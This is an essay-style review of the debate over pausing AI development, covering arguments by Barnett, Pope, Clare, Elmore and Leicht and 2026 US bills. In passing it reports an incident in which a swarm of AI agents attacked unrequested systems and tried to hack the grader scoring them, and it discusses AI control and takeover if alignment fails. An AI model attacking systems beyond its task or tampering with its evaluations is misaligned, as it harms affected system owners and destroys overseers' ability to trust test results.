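Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide, and that bans only delay this. They draw nearly the opposite lesson from two of Barnett's 2023 examples, nuclear power and human cloning. America could give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning is still banned, but it would take decades or centuries to bring any competitive advantage. They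 think nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

This does not strictly contradict the 2023 estimate, which was for a delay of more than ten years. But if full automation is inevitable, a pause cannot be permanent, so there is no danger of never getting AI. The case against a pause then depends more on what people lose while they wait. Barnett and colleagues stress this loss, arguing that automation should be sped up because it could bring great wealth and medical cures that extend billions of lives. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

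In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the same three founders respond to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares give no real evidence for their thesis. They also argue, as Belrose does, that companies make AI safer by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong.

Barnett has also added an objection to *Astronomical Waste*. He thinks future AIs will probably matter morally in their own right. Human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, but if AIs caused it, they could still build a valuable civilization, so the galaxies would not go to waste. This helps explain how he can put the chance that intelligent life dies out this century at only about 1%, which is not an estimate of the risk to people.

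Commenters on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* disagreed about whether Barnett's views had changed around the time he co-founded Mechanize. One thought the founders had held similar views well before then. Another thought Barnett's predictions had stayed much the same but he had come to see them more favorably. Barnett now has a financial interest in faster AI through the company, which did not exist when he wrote the 2023 essay. The later essays also go further, since in 2023 he was open to licensing powerful systems and to making AI companies carry liability insurance.

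### Pope on who controls the machines

Barnett feared the kind of government that a long ban would require. Quintin Pope feared that AI would concentrate power with or without a ban, because he thought AIs were much easier to control than people. An employer can threaten or bribe a worker, but a developer can test a thousand versions of a threat on the same AI and erase its memory each time. Developers also have direct access to the AI's network, as Belrose stressed, and the AI has no legal rights it could use to object.

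The most capable models are expensive to train, so rich organizations will tend to own them. Rulers and companies now need many people to cooperate with them, and those people can refuse. Pope expected governments and the wealthy to eventually be able to turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". He thought GPT-4 was already good enough to search written or transcribed conversations for political dissent.

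Pope acknowledged that AI could also spread power. Running a model costs far less than training it, so ordinary people can get access to skills that only the powerful could once afford to hire. He therefore thought rules that permanently reserved the best AI for a few users were among the most dangerous.

He did not oppose every pause. He thought a pause that bound all the leading labs equally would very likely spread power, because others could catch up, while one that bound only half of them would probably concentrate it in the labs that carried on. He guessed that slowing hardware would also spread power, since large organizations gain most from more compute. He thought AI regulation might also spread power on average, if the countries furthest behind had the weakest rules. China was an exception, because it was an authoritarian state already ahead of most Western countries.

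Belrose and Alexander see a danger in the catching up that Pope counts as a benefit. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same conflict. Some risks call for tighter control over powerful models, while the risk of concentrated power calls for wider access, so a remedy for one can make the other worse.

Whether a pause binds "all" the leading labs depends on which labs are counted. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement asking for government help to build tools that could slow AI if necessary. A pause covering those four companies would come close to Pope's first case within America, but if Chinese labs carried on, it would look more like his second.

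Pope was more worried about regulators who approve AI systems one at a time. A panel with broad discretion could veto any use it disliked, and political factions would fight to control it. The panel would also have a strong incentive never to accept that anyone had solved alignment, because its power would depend on the problem remaining unsolved. This incentive is another way the indefinite pause Barnett described could come about, and it is a more serious objection to Manheim's reviewing body than to a simple halt. Pope wanted regulators to decide only on narrow safety grounds, using objective measures, and wanted laws against using AI for mass censorship.

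*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later EA Forum post, also warns that many forms of international restraint would centralize AI development, especially if they let some safe work go ahead. It still recommends trying hard to gain the ability to slow AI.

The anonymous researcher thought Pope had missed the most obvious objection, that AIs may become much more intelligent than the people trying to control them. A commenter added that an AI able to edit its own code could use Pope's methods on itself. Pope replied that AIs get their aims from their training data, and that even simple training methods would most likely work on superhuman systems. That November, he and Belrose published an essay arguing that AI is easy to control.

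Pope's warning about concentrated power is most serious if alignment goes well, because a small group could then have AI workers, soldiers and censors who never refuse an order. If alignment fails, power may pass to the AIs themselves, and it will matter much less who owns them.

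## An anonymous lab researcher and Stephen Clare: the campaign itself could do harm

Belrose, Barnett and Pope mostly argued about what a pause would do. The anonymous researcher thought a public campaign for one would do harm, but was only moderately confident. Private advocacy seemed to be working. Prominent people had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce. A California bill had taken up "responsible scaling", under which developers stop if their models become too dangerous.

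### Why wait for a dangerous model?

The researcher preferred a conditional pause mainly because it would come later. By then, safety researchers would have stronger models to study, and society would know more about how people misuse them. A later pause might also last longer, since people should become more willing to stop as the evidence of danger gets clearer. It should also be easier to win support for, because most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The researcher doubted that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would even be better than the usual practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear.

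Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a similar argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress but says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei has an interest in this view of 2023, since a pause then would have stopped Anthropic from building the models it now sells.

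Manheim defended his proposed ban on models larger than GPT-4 in the comments, arguing that nobody could write a clear test for when a model is too risky and that treaties take years to negotiate. The researcher replied that "more powerful than GPT-4" is also a test of risk, and that governments could start work on a conditional pause immediately. Elmore also objected to waiting, arguing that nobody knows where the dangerous line is and that if developers stop just short of it, a single violation could be disastrous.

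Inspectors can apply a size limit before anyone trains the model, which is a clear advantage. The researcher wanted to test models after training, which has proved harder than it sounded. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. A pause that depends on test results is hard to trust if models can interfere with the tests.

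### How public pressure could do harm

The researcher expected that most attempts to reach the public would fail, but worried about what would happen if one succeeded. Campaigners get people's attention for about five words, so the public would demand an unconditional pause.

Companies would then have to please a large audience that cannot easily judge technical work. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, so labs might put their effort into safety work that looks good and, at the extreme, replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff. Alignment research would be especially vulnerable, because the best of it is detailed and hard to explain. The researcher believed the best alignment work happens inside AI labs, and therefore considered this danger alone enough to decide against a public campaign.

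Governments might also choose policies because they look good. The researcher cited examples from environmental policy, such as bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. If the public turned against training on human ratings, regulators might make it so burdensome that labs let AIs improve themselves instead, which the researcher thought would be much worse.

A campaign that reaches much of the public will also be controversial, and controversy can cause deadlock. The researcher cited "Secret Congress", the theory that American legislators cooperate best on issues voters are not watching. If AI safety became a prominent public dispute, politicians might be unable to pass rules they would otherwise have passed quietly.

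A legislature deadlocked over AI will not pass showy, harmful rules about it. Bad laws and deadlock are therefore partly alternatives, so these harms do not simply add up.

The researcher saw only one advantage in the campaign, but called it huge. Public pressure creates political will, so governments and labs would get more done. Campaigners might also play "bad cop" while someone else negotiated a subtler policy. The researcher thought this worked only when the right policy was fairly obvious, which it isn't in alignment.

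The researcher objected partly to the campaigners themselves, not trusting them to choose good strategies or to try to form accurate beliefs. The researcher also found it demoralizing that overconfident claims got so much attention. It had helped that protesters had recently targeted Meta instead of the labs most concerned with safety, and that Elmore had acknowledged the overhang problem.

The researcher's essay doesn't mention a related danger, that if campaigners demand a halt at GPT-4 and it turns out to be harmless, people may ignore them when a dangerous model arrives. Amodei is one counterexample, since he thinks the 2023 alarm was premature but now wants to slow down. However, as the head of an AI company, he has much better information than most voters.

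### Clare on proof of safety

Clare also worried about how a demand for a pause would sound. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, he notes that people who block housing do not say they are against houses. The most effective such group in Britain calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England. In the 1940s its campaigns helped shape a planning system in which officials allow new houses only when they are in the "public interest". They rarely give permission, and often attach onerous conditions when they do.

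Clare suggested asking for a similar system for AI. Companies would have to prove to planners that their models were safe, and provide independent audits, environmental assessments and compensation for people who lost their jobs. If no company could meet these requirements, AI development would stop for a while without anyone having called for a halt. Clare thought this was closer to what people worried about AI want, since many of them are also excited about its benefits.

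Commenters pointed out that if nobody can prove an advanced model safe, asking for proof amounts to asking for a pause. Elmore had already asked for this change in the burden of proof but called it a pause. Clare's example of England's planning restrictions, which date from the 1940s and are still in force, also supports Barnett's fear that strict rules can turn into a lasting ban. A planning system for AI might therefore be easier to win than a pause but harder to end.

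A survey that a commenter cited under Clare's essay modestly supports his view. An estimated 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, 25% would oppose it and 20% were neutral. For regulation like the Food and Drug Administration's, 70% were in favor and 21% against. Only the pause results include a neutral group, which makes the gap in support look larger than it is. Among people who took a side, about 67% supported a pause and 77% supported regulation. The polling firm YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favor of a pause, using somewhat less neutral wording.

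A pause was popular in 2023, but a poll does not show how much people care or whether they would still support a pause after an opposing campaign.

### Why campaign in public?

Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause, and thought the public was less likely to garble this demand than the researcher feared, because "Pause AI" was simple and hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, whereas "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Her model was the animal welfare movement, in which some groups negotiate with meat companies while others protest or break into farms to film the conditions. Companies make concessions to the moderates because the alternative is worse for them. She argued that public support would likewise help politicians resist AI lobbyists and help outside evaluators get access to models. She also argued that if safety advocates stayed quiet, people would hear about AI mainly from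 the companies selling it.

Charlie Harrison, commenting on Clare's essay, similarly argued that the protest group Extinction Rebellion helped make a 2050 target for net zero emissions mainstream in Britain by demanding one for 2025. Harrison also doubted that housing was a good comparison, because construction companies are much less powerful than AI companies and housing involves no comparable geopolitical rivalry.

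This is known as the *radical flank effect*, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. The effect helps only if the moderate demand is worth meeting. Almost any cut in emissions helps the climate, but Belrose thought a partial AI pause would be worse than no pause.

Geoffrey Miller defended the campaign for a different reason. He thought regulation was too slow and weak to stop an AI arms race, and wanted campaigners to stigmatize the industry so that it lost funding, talent and public support. But a stigmatized company would care even more about appearances, which is what the researcher feared, and the first people to leave the company might be those who worry most about safety.

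Barnett and Stein-Perlman disagreed about whether it can be right to campaign for a policy one thinks is mistaken. Stein-Perlman accepted that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but thought advocating one would do more good than harm, mostly in ways other than bringing it about. Barnett answered that effective altruists should not advocate bad things expecting to fail and get something good instead. Stein-Perlman replied that an indefinite pause was not necessarily bad, and that advocating a bad policy can clearly have good results. Barnett said people should be very suspicious of such arguments.

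Barnett's rule is sensible, especially since the campaign might succeed. It counts against anyone who prefers a conditional pause but joins a campaign for an unconditional one to gain leverage, though not against Elmore, who wants the pause she asks for.

### The data center moratorium

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction. In *Press Play To Continue*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht connects the bill to growing protests for a pause and argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He prefers to start with transparency rules and outside audits, then make narrow changes where these reveal problems.

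The bill is evidence that a protest's demand can lose its nuance by the time it reaches a legislature. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at the recent protests, who wanted company leaders and then America and China to agree to a conditional pause. The proposal that reached Congress was an American ban on new data centers, though *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that it had an international element, a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without similar protections for safety, workers and the environment.

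Leicht thought the bill had the wrong supporters. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy, but the Democratic moderates Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". The radical flank effect depends on moderates who want a milder version of the same thing, and Leicht saw none. He expected politicians to condemn the pause because it was an easy way to show they were not against technology. If the coalition won, he thought it would pass a domestic ban before the next election and leave the treaty for later.

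*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that the politics of AI is changing too quickly for such predictions, and that national security officials would strongly oppose a pause by America alone. It also says it is odd to assume that safety advocates could make a pause popular but have no say in its design. It argues that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so safety advocates should try to steer it. Leicht answered that he also expected the movement, but feared that safety advocates would damage their own cause by joining it. He added that a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress might also be strong enough to overrule the security officials.

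Leicht is more convincing about the treaty, because nobody in the exchange explains how a domestic ban would lead to one. The 2023 post *We're Not Ready* raises a similar problem. It tentatively concludes that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, was patchily enforced, and didn't affect hardware or algorithms.

A public movement also cannot choose everyone who joins it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, reported that the suspect in a 2026 attack had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI unequivocally condemned the attack and all violence.

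### Congress after the September warnings

Leicht predicted that a failed pause campaign would leave "a much worse environment of AI politics". By December 2026 there was little sign of this. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their own products. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports several new bipartisan efforts within a week. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to assess AI systems, citing recent hacking by swarms of AI agents. Karpf (2026), who doubts that the industry should police itself, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call for slower progress.

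There has still been plenty of deadlock. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. This is weak evidence that publicity caused the deadlock, since Congress has passed little major bipartisan legislation on any subject for years. Elmore's own nightmare in 2023 was that Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and turn his opponents against it.

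*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
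| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and a federal agency can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The limits it allows are much closer to the researcher's conditional pause than to a ban on data centers. They also weaken Leicht's claim that nobody would take up a milder version of the demand.

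The FRONTIER Act's history is less encouraging for bipartisanship. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

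Pause advocates are partly responsible for the moratorium bill. Sanders dealt publicly with some of them and repeated their arguments in the Senate, although many of the bill's supporters cared more about jobs or the environment. The advocates' connection to the December bills is weaker. Solender links the September efforts to the employees' warnings and the hacking incidents. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI is now speeding up its own development and because the swarm incident alarmed him. Three years of campaigning may have made slowing AI a familiar option before these events, but nobody can know how Congress would have reacted without it.

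Private lobbying has had a clearer success. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. It also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and America, in which reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

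The researcher's main fear, that labs would work on looking safe, is the hardest to test from outside. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. In November he proposed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Inside access is harder to fake than a reassuring statement, but a company can still redact what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.
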